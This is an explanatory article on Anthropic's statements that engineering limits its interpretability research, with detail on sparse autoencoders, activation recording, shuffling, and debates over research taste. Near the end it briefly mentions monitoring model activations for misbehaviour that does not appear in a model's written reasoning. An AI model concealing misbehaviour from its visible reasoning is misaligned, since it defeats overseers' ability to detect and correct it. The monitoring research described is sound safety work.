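# Anthropic's claim that engineering limits interpretability research

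## What Anthropic has said about engineers, 2021 to 2026

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained AI model. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, has one of the field's larger teams. Its best-known member is Chris Olah, who co-founded the company and previously led the interpretability team at OpenAI. Since 2021 Olah and several colleagues have argued publicly that Anthropic's research badly needs strong software engineers, including people with no background in machine learning research. In 2021 the argument was about the company as a whole. Anthropic applied it in 2024 to one central problem in interpretability, and in 2026 to the interpretability team's engineering and infrastructure in general.

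### Terms

Training a language model adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, and produces a program that can translate or summarise a text by steps that no person designed. Anthropic's team tries to recover those steps, work known as mechanistic interpretability. *Research Scientist, Interpretability*, an Anthropic job advertisement from April 2024, states that mechanistic interpretability "aims to discover how neural network parameters map to meaningful algorithms". The work resembles reverse-engineering a compiled program without its source code.

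While a model processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and a feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something a person can recognise. Sometimes a feature coincides with a single neuron. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a podcast interview from August 2021, Olah described such a neuron in CLIP, an OpenAI model that pairs images with captions. The neuron responds to the colour yellow, the written word "yellow", and the words "lemon" and "banana".

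More often, a feature is spread over many neurons, as a direction in the space of possible activations. The July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, gives the usual formula. If features 1, 2, … are present with strengths x₁, x₂, … and have directions W₁, W₂, …, together they contribute x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … to the activations.

A list of 1,000 numbers can represent only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. A model can therefore store more features than it has neurons, though the features then interfere with one another somewhat. Researchers call this superposition. It makes single neurons hard to interpret, because one neuron takes part in many unrelated features. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic relied on sparse autoencoders to address this problem. These are a form of dictionary learning in which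 researchers train a second network to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large set.

Research engineers and research scientists both do this work. Employers hire the engineers mainly for their skill in building software and the scientists mainly for their research record. Both may design experiments and write code, but engineers are usually responsible for more of the shared software and computing systems that experiments run on.

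A bottleneck is the input that would raise research output the most if a laboratory had slightly more of it. A laboratory can depend entirely on good ideas and still gain more from another engineer than from another idea, if it already has untested ideas waiting for software. A job can also be hard to fill without being a bottleneck, since a company may search for months for a specialist who would change little. Employers often use the word more loosely, for any shortage that slows them down.

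### 2021: engineers for the whole company

Anthropic had 17 employees when Olah spoke to 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked which vacancies deserved attention. Olah answered that Anthropic's top priorities were two engineering jobs and a security job, although people tend to assume that a machine learning laboratory most needs machine learning researchers. He expected hiring for some other posts, including "a variety of research roles", to go more slowly for the rest of the year.

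Both engineering jobs centred on the cluster, the supercomputer Anthropic used for all its work on large models. An infrastructure engineer would keep it running and provide the tools for using it. Researchers were doing that work themselves at the time, and Olah described them as "experts in a different topic who are playing at knowing what they're doing". The second job was called "systems researcher", though Olah counted it as engineering. This person would work out how to split a very large model across many GPUs, the chips that do the computing, and how to move data between them efficiently. Few organisations had worked with models that large, so there was little existing practice to copy.

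Olah played down machine learning knowledge for this second job. The hire would need strong engineering skills, especially in efficiency and distributed systems (programs that run across many connected computers), and would have to learn some machine learning on the job. For the infrastructure job, Olah asked for experience with networking and Kubernetes, a framework for running software on large groups of machines. The security specialist would protect Anthropic's models and research from theft and help confine code-writing models that might misbehave during experiments.

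None of the three jobs was specific to interpretability. A more reliable cluster would help interpretability researchers, but also colleagues training a new model or studying human feedback. Olah described good engineers and good researchers as hard to hire, and did not say that engineers were scarcer. He claimed that, with the staff it had, Anthropic would gain most from filling these posts. For the two engineering jobs, he supported this with rough estimates of how much each hire would save on computing and, for the infrastructure post, how much researcher time it would save. He based the case for the security job on the danger of theft and misuse, and gave no such estimate.

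For interpretability, Olah described a different vacancy, for a data visualisation specialist. Olah told 80,000 Hours that new lines of research often open up once the right tools exist, as early chemistry seems to have depended on the development of glassware. Large models produce so much data that it is hard to navigate. Someone who could build interactive graphics for the web and knew some mathematics could therefore join the daily cycle of research and help colleagues see what they were studying. This is the closest Olah came in the interview to saying that interpretability lacked engineering, and the claim is modest. Olah called the role a powerful enabler of such research but did not put it among the top three priorities.

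Anthropic's website listed separate openings for machine learning researchers and a machine learning engineer, but Olah said in the interview that the company was looking for an "ML generalist", someone who was not attached to either label and would do whatever moved the research forward. Researchers and engineers there constantly programmed in pairs. As an example of what an engineer could achieve, Olah gave Tom Brown, whom he described as "really primarily an engineer" and who was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

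Three months later, Anthropic employee Andy Jones put the case more bluntly in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, posted on 23 November 2021 to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people concerned about risks from AI discuss them. "We are bottlenecked on aligned engineering talent", Jones wrote, where "aligned" means sharing the company's concern with safety. Jones said that Anthropic would always welcome more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. Jones added that several other AI safety organisations felt the same, but did not name those that had said so.

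The claim again covered Anthropic's safety work as a whole, and by extension the field's. Jones attributed the shortage to a recent change in the field. Before GPT-3, people who worried about advanced AI could mostly only predict what might go wrong. Afterwards they had a system to experiment on, but such experiments need custom software with hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had trained to build software like that.

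Jones suggested that readers judge themselves by whether they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine learning library such as PyTorch. Programmers submit such a change as a "pull request", which the library's maintainers review before accepting it. Jones chose this test because it was close to the daily work of Anthropic's staff. In person, Jones also asked people for their thoughts on AI and the future, and they passed if they gave a considered answer. The post is not quite consistent about alignment, because its headline claim concerns *aligned* engineers, but Jones listed caring about AI safety as desirable rather than required. The only two firm requirements were being a great software engineer and being easy to get on with.

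Jones denied that Anthropic drew a hard line between engineers and researchers. Researchers used to write a prototype and hand it to engineers to clean up. Jones said that work on large models had ended that division, because even the prototype now took serious engineering. Jones's evidence was anecdotal. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, the graphs of a model's progress in training, while one of its purest researchers had spent a week rewriting the protocol that programs on different machines use to call one another. Jones thought the old picture hurt good engineers, who saw engineering jobs as second-rate, applied for research posts instead, and did badly in interviews that tested their weaker skills.

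Readers questioned both the entry requirements and the shortage. One said they were a good software developer who knew almost no machine learning. Jones replied that someone who already knew multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability would need the equivalent of a few months' full-time study before machine learning stopped being what held back their application. Without the mathematics, preparation would take longer and be harder to predict. Candidates could therefore start with "no machine learning background", but many would still need months to prepare.

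Another reader was puzzled by the shortage because software engineers seemed to make up most of the people at effective altruism meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area. Jones replied that many of them didn't know they were wanted, that many had the wrong skills, with the gap less in machine learning than in numerical and distributed systems, and that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". A third reader objected that "great" was too vague to be useful. Jones answered that several engineers in the field had tried and failed to define it, so the test had to stand in for a definition.

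These answers narrow the claim considerably. Anthropic lacked people near the top of the profession with experience in particular kinds of system, though programmers in general were plentiful. The company also caused part of the shortage itself by wanting staff in San Francisco for at least a quarter of each month. Jones conceded that this "certainly loses us some talent", but Anthropic then thought the benefit to its working culture was worth the loss.

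### 2023 to 2026: engineers for interpretability

Anthropic extended the claim to interpretability in October 2023, when it announced the results of *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations of a small language model into features that people could interpret. The next task was to do the same for models many times larger. The company wrote that it felt for the first time that the main obstacle was "engineering rather than science".

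By the following April the interpretability team had 17 members, as many as the whole company had in 2021. The figure comes from "Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability", a short recruitment notice by Olah, Shan Carter, Adam Jermyn, Josh Batson and Tom Henighan in Anthropic's April 2024 *Circuits Updates*. They estimated that the entire field had perhaps 50 full-time positions, which would put about a third of them at Anthropic. They wrote that the company had hired ten people for the team during 2023 and expected to keep growing it substantially in 2024 and into 2025, in several kinds of role, but warned that these plans might change. The five said they were publishing the plans because, in such a small field, one employer's view of what it lacks matters unusually to anyone choosing a career there.

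Anthropic made the strongest version of the claim in a job advertisement the same month, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*. It described superposition as the main blocker to understanding large language models. Based on *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic said it believed that the problem "has transitioned from an open research question to primarily an engineering challenge". The company was therefore more eager than ever to fill the post.

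The reasoning has two steps. First, researchers had not known whether any method could separate features that share neurons, and one had now done so in a small model. Second, the remaining work was to run that method on much larger models, which is a matter of computing and software. The second step was a forecast, and the word "primarily" left room for some science. The claim also covers only superposition, so someone who accepted it in full could still think that other parts of interpretability were short of ideas.

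Notes from the same team partly support the forecast. By July 2024 the researchers had trained a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features, so the method did scale. But in the April issue of *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues said they had no gold-standard way to assess the quality of the features. They relied on a numerical score, and cautioned that it tracked usefulness imperfectly and might stop tracking it at a large enough scale. Better infrastructure would therefore produce more features without showing which of them were good.

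In July, three months after the advertisement, Olah, the team's senior researcher, wrote of "very significant progress" on superposition, which Olah would have named as the most important open problem a year earlier. Olah now saw five further hurdles to a mechanistic understanding of neural networks, and superposition was not fully solved either. The 13 million features included some for San Francisco neighbourhoods, yet Claude could answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections, which suggested that at least a hundred times as many features remained to be found. Barring significant breakthroughs, Olah wrote, features rarer than some level might be impossible to isolate. Whether a much more efficient form of dictionary learning exists is a scientific question. Olah was describing a problem on which engineering had brought large gains but might reach a limit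 without new ideas.

In April 2026, Anthropic was running a version of the advertisement, also titled *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, with milder and broader wording. Anthropic no longer gave superposition as the justification. It wrote that the team's methods had become part of safety audits of the most advanced models, "with real deadlines", and that as the research matured, "engineering and infrastructure have become a bottleneck". Applicants needed no research experience. The phrase "a bottleneck" allows for others, and Anthropic did not rank this one above a shortage of research ideas, computing power or anything else.

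Olah may have sought about ten research engineers around the same time. Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic*, an undated item on a financial website, reports a social media post in which he asked for engineers with experience in machine learning infrastructure and did not require experience in interpretability. That would be as many people as the team hired in all of 2023. The item paraphrases the post without quoting it, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording.

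Anthropic has not consistently repeated Jones's other point, that engineers and researchers are hardly separate. In 2024 it told applicants for the engineering post that it had no boundaries between engineering and research and expected all technical staff to contribute to both. It left that sentence out of the 2026 version, which it used to ask for people who can translate "research needs into engineering solutions". But in January 2026, on its general careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, Anthropic still described engineers as doing lots of research and advised people with an engineering background to apply as engineers because they would do better in the interviews. Jones had given much the same advice four years earlier.

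Between 2021 and 2026, both the stated cause of the engineering shortage and its scope changed. In 2021, Olah and Jones attributed the shortage to the size of the models and the software needed to experiment on them at all. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic said it needed engineers because a scientific success was ready to be scaled up, and in 2026 because a maturing research programme had audits to deliver. Quoting the 2021 statements as evidence about interpretability, or the 2026 statement as proof that engineering is its chief constraint, attributes to Anthropic a claim it did not make.

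All of these statements come from an employer seeking applicants, or from its staff. Olah was describing vacancies to people planning their careers, and Jones closed by asking readers to apply. Both also had a reason to stress the need for engineers, since they believed that engineers undervalued engineering jobs and needed persuading. The claim may still be true, because a company that advertises for the wrong people wastes its own time. Olah's expectation in 2021 that hiring for other posts would be slower is better evidence of priorities than the wording of an advertisement. But showing that engineering is a bottleneck in the strict sense requires comparing the effect of one more engineer with that of one more of something else. Only Olah attempted this comparison. He guessed that an hour of an infrastructure engineer's work would free more than an hour of researchers' time, but he was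 describing a single vacancy at a company of 17 people.

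## Why studying large models takes so much engineering

Anthropic's 2024 claim that superposition had become mainly an engineering challenge came from one kind of experiment. Researchers run a model on a large amount of text and record its activations. They store and shuffle the activations, train a sparse autoencoder on them, and inspect the features it learns. Finally, they change a feature while the model is running to test whether the feature does what they think.

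For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic used this method on a model with one layer and 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) used it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They wrote that nobody had known whether the method would work on large models. Practical engineering problems or some deeper difference between large and small models might have prevented it.

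### Recording activations

On a small model, a researcher can record a layer's output with a few lines of code, by attaching a "hook" that saves the output each time the model runs. On very large models this is far too slow or fails. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that much ordinary infrastructure doesn't work at that size, so safety research of any kind on such models probably needs a lot of specialised engineering first.

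Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a recent case from outside Anthropic. Goodfire, which develops interpretability methods, wanted to train a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from Moonshot. It needed activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), or about half of English Wikipedia. At 100 tokens a second, which Goodfire gives as an example of a naive approach, collecting them would take 347 days.

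Goodfire's engineers therefore started from SGLang, an open-source inference server (a program for running large models quickly). Inference servers gain speed by rearranging the work, which makes activations hard to record. SGLang joins tokens from unrelated documents into one long list, and cuts long documents into pieces and processes them separately. Kimi K2 Thinking is also too big for one GPU, so Goodfire spread it over eight, and for much of the calculation each GPU has only part of the result. Saving all the data from each GPU would produce fragments of activations, or eight copies of the same ones, without showing which token each belonged to.

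Goodfire avoided the fragments by copying the activations at a point in the layer where the eight GPUs have just combined their results. Moving the data off the GPUs took more care, because a GPU does no useful work while it waits for a transfer to finish. The modified server first copies the activations into a reserved area of the GPU's own memory, which is quick, and carries on with the next batch of text. Meanwhile, a separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory. Another sorts the mixed batches back into documents, labels every activation with its document and position, compresses the result and writes it to disk. A labelling mistake might not crash anything, but it would lead researchers to find features that seemed to respond to the wrong words.

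The engineers also saved work by leaving out support for CUDA graphs, a way of pre-recording GPU instructions that mainly helps when a model generates text. They only needed the model to process existing text, which it can do many tokens at a time, much faster than generating new text one token at a time.

The finished system recorded 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, so ten machines could do the whole job in six hours. Goodfire estimates that a more naive approach would have taken nearly a week on the same hardware. Like Anthropic, Goodfire was recruiting, and its post ends by inviting engineers and researchers to get in touch. But the post gives enough detail for other engineers to judge how hard the work was.

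### Storing and shuffling them

Goodfire's recordings took up about 33 TB after compression. Anthropic had to handle more. It described the problem in a June 2024 post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, which it has since recommended to job applicants. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the post by OwnYourAI, a consultancy that sells this kind of system, Anthropic needed to shuffle 100 TB of activations. The summary also refers loosely to petabytes (thousands of terabytes), as does Strad, a recent graduate who wrote up Anthropic's accompanying video discussion for the Effective Altruism Forum, but 100 TB is the more specific figure.

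The amount of text that 100 TB represents depends on the model's width, which is how many numbers the model passes from layer to layer for each token. Anthropic has not published Claude 3 Sonnet's width. If it were 4,096, a figure chosen only for illustration, then at two bytes per number each token would take 8,192 bytes, and 100 TB would cover about 12 billion token positions.

The recorded activations need shuffling because the autoencoder trains on small batches. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document and have related activations, so an unshuffled batch might come entirely from one recipe or one court judgment. The autoencoder would adjust to recipes, then to court judgments, and would learn less about what they share with other text.

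Shuffling is trivial if the data fits in a computer's memory. Suppose instead that there are 100 TB of data and the machine has room for 1 TB. The naive method assigns each activation at random to one of 100 output files. To make each file, the machine reads all 100 TB and keeps only the activations assigned to that file, so it reads 10,000 TB in total. Anthropic began with a method of this type, and according to OwnYourAI's summary, it was a bottleneck that lasted several days.

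Anthropic replaced its earlier method with a multi-pass shuffle. In the simplest version, a machine reads the data once and splits the activations at random into 100 piles of about 1 TB each. It then loads one pile at a time, shuffles it in memory and writes it out. This requires reading 200 TB in total instead of 10,000 TB, and many machines can share the work. With another round of splitting, the same method could handle 100 times as much data, or 10 petabytes.

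Strad reports that shuffling slowed Anthropic's team more and more until a redesign was worth the time. The computer science involved isn't new. An engineer who has built large data systems may well have met the problem before, while an interpretability researcher may have no reason to think about it until experiments start to take days longer. This is part of the argument for hiring people from outside the field.

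### Training the sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has two layers. The first, the encoder, takes the activations x for one token and computes a strength for every feature:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights for feature i, and bᵢ is a learned number that sets how easily the feature switches on. The maximum makes the strength exactly zero whenever the sum is negative. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activations by adding up the directions dᵢ of the active features, plus a constant b:

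x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Training adjusts all of these numbers to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. Templeton and colleagues used the average, over many tokens, of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x)‖d₁‖ + f₂(x)‖d₂‖ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The rest is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖dᵢ‖, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by halving a feature's strength and doubling the length of its direction, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

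The number λ, which the team set to 5, balances the two terms. If the activations contain an amount p of a feature whose direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the other active features, using that feature at strength a contributes (p − a)² + 5a to the loss. The best strength is p − 2.5, or zero if p is below 2.5. Weak features therefore drop out entirely, leaving a short list of strong ones for a person to read.

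Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. They chose the activations that pass between layers partly because there are fewer of them than there are inside a layer, so training takes less compute. The memory figures below again assume a width of 4,096 and two bytes per weight.

| Features | Dead features | Live features (approx.) | Weights | Memory for weights |
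|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million | 8.6 billion | 17 GB |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 34 billion | 69 GB |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 279 billion | 557 GB |

Each feature has 4,096 weights in the encoder and 4,096 in the decoder, so the largest autoencoder, with 34 million features, has about 279 billion weights. The H100, an Nvidia chip in wide use in 2024, has 80 GB of memory, and the weights alone would nearly fill seven of them. Training needs several times more memory, because the usual method also stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight.

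Strad confirms that Anthropic's autoencoders became too large for a single GPU, so the team had to work out how to distribute the parameters. One natural way to do this is to give each GPU a share of the features. Each GPU then computes the strengths of its own features and its part of the reconstruction. The GPUs must add these parts together at every training step to calculate the error, so a badly planned split leaves expensive GPUs idle while others finish.

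Mistakes in a run of this size cost a lot of money, so Templeton and colleagues first trained many smaller autoencoders. The computing a run needs grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. When they used the best combination of the two for each computing budget, the loss fell along a predictable curve as the budget increased. They used this pattern to choose how long to train the largest autoencoder.

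For all three autoencoders, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. A less impressive result is that a high share of features were dead, meaning they never activated over a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest autoencoder had eight times as many features as the middle one but only about four times as many live ones. Olah was probably referring to its 12 million live features when he wrote of 13 million in July 2024.

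Templeton and colleagues expected better training procedures to reduce the waste. A later recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website for research by Anthropic's team, sets the starting values so that roughly 10,000 features respond to each data point. This is meant to avoid dead features. It is hard to say whether finding such a recipe counts as engineering or research.

### Inspecting features

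After training, a feature is only a number and a direction, so researchers find out what it responds to by collecting the passages of text that activate it most strongly. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from each feature's top 20 passages, along with a larger random sample. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and monuments. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

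Finding 20 passages for one feature is easy, but Anthropic needed them for millions of features across 100 million data points. For 34 million features, a complete table would have 3.4 quadrillion entries. If each data point is one token with 300 active features, only about 30 billion of those entries are nonzero, but that is still too many to search each time someone opens a feature's page. According to OwnYourAI's summary, Anthropic divided the data among many machines and combined their partial results over several passes.

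People cannot read millions of pages of examples, so Anthropic automated some of the reading. For each of four chosen features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Opus scored about 1,000 activations according to how well the text matched the feature's proposed meaning. The text matched very well when the activation was strong and less well when it was weak. Templeton and colleagues chose these features for being easy to interpret and warned that the four were not representative. They had more trouble measuring whether a feature responds every time its subject comes up. Faster software makes such tests quicker to run, but someone still has to devise them.

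### Changing features during a run

A feature might respond to bridges without affecting anything the model writes. Researchers test for this by changing the feature's strength partway through a run. To change it from fᵢ(x) to c, they add (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ to the activations and run the remaining layers. Anthropic's *Interpretability info sheet* gives the example of Golden Gate Claude, a version of the model with the bridge feature turned up, which kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

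For this step, the software must change activations as well as read them, and it must do so while the model is generating text, the slower mode that Goodfire had left aside. Goodfire built its version on top of the recording system and found that this made the work simpler. Its researchers could turn features of Kimi K2 Thinking up or down while the model was reasoning through a coding problem. When a test takes seconds to set up instead of, say, an hour, researchers can try hunches as well as their most promising ideas.

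### What an engineer's time is worth

Olah's rough estimates to 80,000 Hours in 2021 covered Anthropic's whole cluster. Olah thought an infrastructure engineer would free "way more than one hour of researcher time" for every hour worked, and compared this with what an earlier podcast guest had said about operations staff.

Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on the cluster, which sometimes broke down or became unusable. Olah thought the same engineer could quite likely improve its uptime and reliability by more than 10%, which he considered equivalent to giving the company millions of dollars. He also expected the systems researcher to raise efficiency by at least 10%.

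On a cluster costing $30 million a year, 10% is $3 million, which would have paid for several engineers in 2021. But both 10% figures are guesses about the first specialist's effect, and a second specialist can't fix breakdowns that the first has already fixed. Olah also valued the extra computing at what it cost, which is right only if the researchers have experiments worth running on it.

A standard formula, which programmers call Amdahl's law, gives a better test for a research project. Let s be the share of the project's time that goes on engineering, and let k be the factor by which a specialist speeds up that part. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

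1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Suppose a specialist does the engineering three times as fast as a researcher who is learning on the job, so k is 3. If engineering takes 60% of the time on a ten-week project, the specialist shortens the project to six weeks, a speed-up of 1.67. If engineering takes 20%, the project still takes almost nine weeks, a speed-up of only 1.15, and no engineer, however fast, could raise that above 1.25.

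The same formula applies to someone who triples the speed of everything except the engineering, such as choosing experiments and making sense of the results. If engineering takes 60% of the project's time, that person makes the project 1.36 times as fast, which is less than the engineer achieves. If engineering takes 20%, that person makes it 2.14 times as fast, compared with 1.15 for the engineer. The two people speed the project up equally when engineering takes half the time.

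These shares are illustrative, and whether engineering is the bottleneck depends on the real ones, which Anthropic's public statements about hiring do not include. The accounts from Anthropic and Goodfire make a high engineering share plausible while a team is building its tools, but they are accounts of engineering problems, so they focus on the projects where engineering took longest.

The share also changes over time. Once a good shuffle or recording system exists, later projects can use it with little extra work, as Goodfire did when it moved on to changing features. Strad reports that Anthropic's researchers constantly had to judge which code they would soon throw away and which they would use long enough to justify building it properly. This is harder to judge when the methods themselves are in question. In June 2026 Anthropic was still developing new kinds of sparse autoencoder, but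 in November *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argued that researchers can interpret single neurons directly after all. If that is right, much of the software for training autoencoders will matter less, although researchers will still need to record activations and search through them.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved over the past year from its long-term aim of fully reverse-engineering models towards safety work with results expected within 18 months, including monitoring models' activations for misbehaviour that does not show in their written reasoning. Monitoring a model in everyday use requires fast and reliable software, so the change could well increase the share of the team's work that is engineering, even as the need for giant autoencoders falls.

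The formula can also understate the engineers' value because it assumes that the project would get done without them. Nobody was going to wait 347 days for Goodfire's recordings, and no researcher could have trained the largest Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoder on a single chip. In such cases the engineers make possible an experiment that the team would otherwise have dropped, and the value of their work depends on the value of the experiment.

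## The case that research taste is scarcer

Engineers can make an experiment possible, but deciding whether it is worth doing takes judgement, which researchers call taste. The main argument against Anthropic's claim is that taste is scarcer than engineering in interpretability, so faster software would mostly help people run experiments that teach them little. Olah and others who have written about taste also value engineers, so the disagreement is mostly about what a team should add next.

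### Two ways to make faster progress

If a team runs n experiments a year with an average value of v, its yearly progress is n × v. Faster engineering raises n, and better taste raises v.

A team that runs 20 experiments worth 1 unit each makes 20 units of progress. It could reach 30 by running 30 such experiments or by running 20 worth 1.5 units each. Both are 50% increases, so the bottleneck is whichever the next hire would raise by the larger percentage, the number of experiments or their average value.

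This slightly overstates the engineer's contribution. A sensible team runs its most promising experiments first, so the extra ones will probably be worse. If the ten additional experiments are worth 0.4 each, progress rises to 24 instead of 30. If the team is measuring the wrong thing, v may be close to zero, and running more experiments would hardly help.

Speed can also make up for some lack of judgement. Someone who can test ten hunches in an afternoon doesn't need to know beforehand which is best. But this only works for small experiments. Training an autoencoder with 34 million features takes too much compute to repeat for ten different hunches.

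### How researchers learn taste

Neel Nanda was one of the first members of Olah's team at Anthropic and later led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he defined taste as having "good intuitions for what the right high-level decisions are going to be". He said it includes choosing a direction within a project and designing an experiment that is easy to run and really tests the hypothesis, though people wrongly think it means only choosing the project.

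Nanda thinks taste takes longer to learn than coding because feedback comes more slowly. Programmers usually find out within minutes or hours whether their code works. Researchers may wait days or weeks to learn whether they designed an experiment well, and months to learn whether the project was a good idea. A researcher who spends ten weeks on each project gets about five lessons a year in choosing projects. Nanda advises newcomers to learn the faster skills first and rely on a mentor's taste in the meantime. He also warns that beginners often become confident in their own ideas before they can recognise the bad ones.

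A shortage of engineers can make a shortage of research taste worse, because engineering affects how fast people learn research taste. If a specialist shortens a ten-week project to six weeks, as in the earlier example, researchers find out how their choices turned out nearly nine times a year instead of five.

Olah holds a similar view of taste. In August 2021, the same month he put two engineering jobs among Anthropic's top priorities, he divided research ability into taste and technique and said taste was probably harder to develop. He suggested that researchers write down problems they think are important and ask a mentor to rate each from one to ten. Where they disagree, they can discuss it or run the experiment. The mentor's rating is a quick substitute for months of work, but it also passes on the mentor's mistakes. Olah based his own career on an unusual judgement of this kind, betting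 that people could understand neural networks in detail when most researchers were not trying to.

These two opinions of Olah's are compatible. A skill can be very hard to learn without being the one a particular team lacks, because a small amount of taste can guide a lot of work. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he takes on about eight junior researchers at a time, puts them in pairs, and meets each pair for an hour and a half a week. If each of the eight works 40 hours a week, six hours of his time guides 320 hours of research. He said they spend most of their time writing code, and he often doesn't read it. But he chooses people who can already work fairly well on their own, so they bring some taste with them.

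How much engineering skill researchers need depends on where they work. Nanda said that academic and independent researchers can often manage with quick, small-scale code. Companies also want people who can work in a large codebase that hundreds of others are changing, a skill that is hard to learn anywhere else. He thinks this skill is valuable, but that a sufficiently good researcher can get by without it.

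Nanda also gave Anthropic's claim some support from a rival laboratory. Google DeepMind's AI safety team had recently set up a small engineering group to speed up everyone's research, and Nanda called it "super impactful". He said a fast, competent engineer could help without knowing anything about research or machine learning. This was partly an advertisement, since the group's leader had asked him to mention the group. But in the same interview he said the field still needed more people who could set new research agendas, and he thought the freedom of a PhD had some advantage for that.

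### Had superposition become an engineering problem?

Later research can test Anthropic's 2024 claim that superposition had become mainly an engineering problem. If the claim was right, larger autoencoders and better software should have brought most of the remaining progress. Otherwise, researchers should have kept finding questions that larger autoencoders could not answer.

In early May 2024, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, published ten predictions about Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders, with a probability for each. He was 99% sure, for example, that people would look at the text that activates a feature and judge whether it made sense. *Scaling Monosemanticity* appeared later that month. Casper counted three of the ten as achieved, including every one he had thought more likely than not.

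He nevertheless wrote that the paper had underperformed. He scored each prediction as 1 if it came true or 0 if it did not, minus the probability he had given it, and the total was −0.74. Three came true, so his probabilities must have added up to 3.74, and the paper fell short of his expectations by less than one prediction. His commentary was much harsher than this score, and in it he began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability work was more about looking safe than being safe.

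Casper's stronger complaint was about the experiments. Anthropic had changed features it had already found and shown that the model's behaviour changed too. Casper wanted researchers to choose a set of changes in advance, make them with an autoencoder, and compare the results with those of other methods, such as further training. Without that comparison, nobody could tell whether autoencoders were any better than simpler tools. Readers replied that it was already valuable to learn that the method worked on a large model, since it might not have. Casper agreed that the experiments were good, and conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult because training an autoencoder costs so much upfront.

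Traders later bet on his list in a Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. It would resolve to yes if researchers publicly achieved at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet or better. It resolved to no, which is weak evidence of slow progress because seven out of ten would have given the same result.

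A more serious problem concerns the automated scores researchers often use to judge features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these scores could distinguish a trained model's features from those of a model that had learned nothing.

They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They studied the trained models, versions from before any training, and versions in which they had replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size. In some of these they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the model. As a control, they fed a trained model new random numbers for every token, even when the same token appeared again.

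For each version, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text, with 32 features active at a time, and picked 100 features at random from each. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of it. It was then given more passages with certain tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marks were in the right places. The score is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing scores 0.5.

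On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to 0.5. At 70 million parameters, the randomised models scored worse than the trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. When Anthropic ran a similar check on its one-layer model in 2023, the scores did distinguish the trained model from a random one. A test that worked on a small model was therefore much less informative on larger ones.

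The random models did well because many of their features simply responded to one word. In an untrained model, one feature responded to "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. Such a feature is easy to explain, but it reflects the text that went into the model and nothing the model has learned. To detect this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

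H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the activity that fall on each token. With logarithms to base 2, H is 0 for a feature that responds to only one token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, where researchers expect more abstract features. The random models' features stayed simple.

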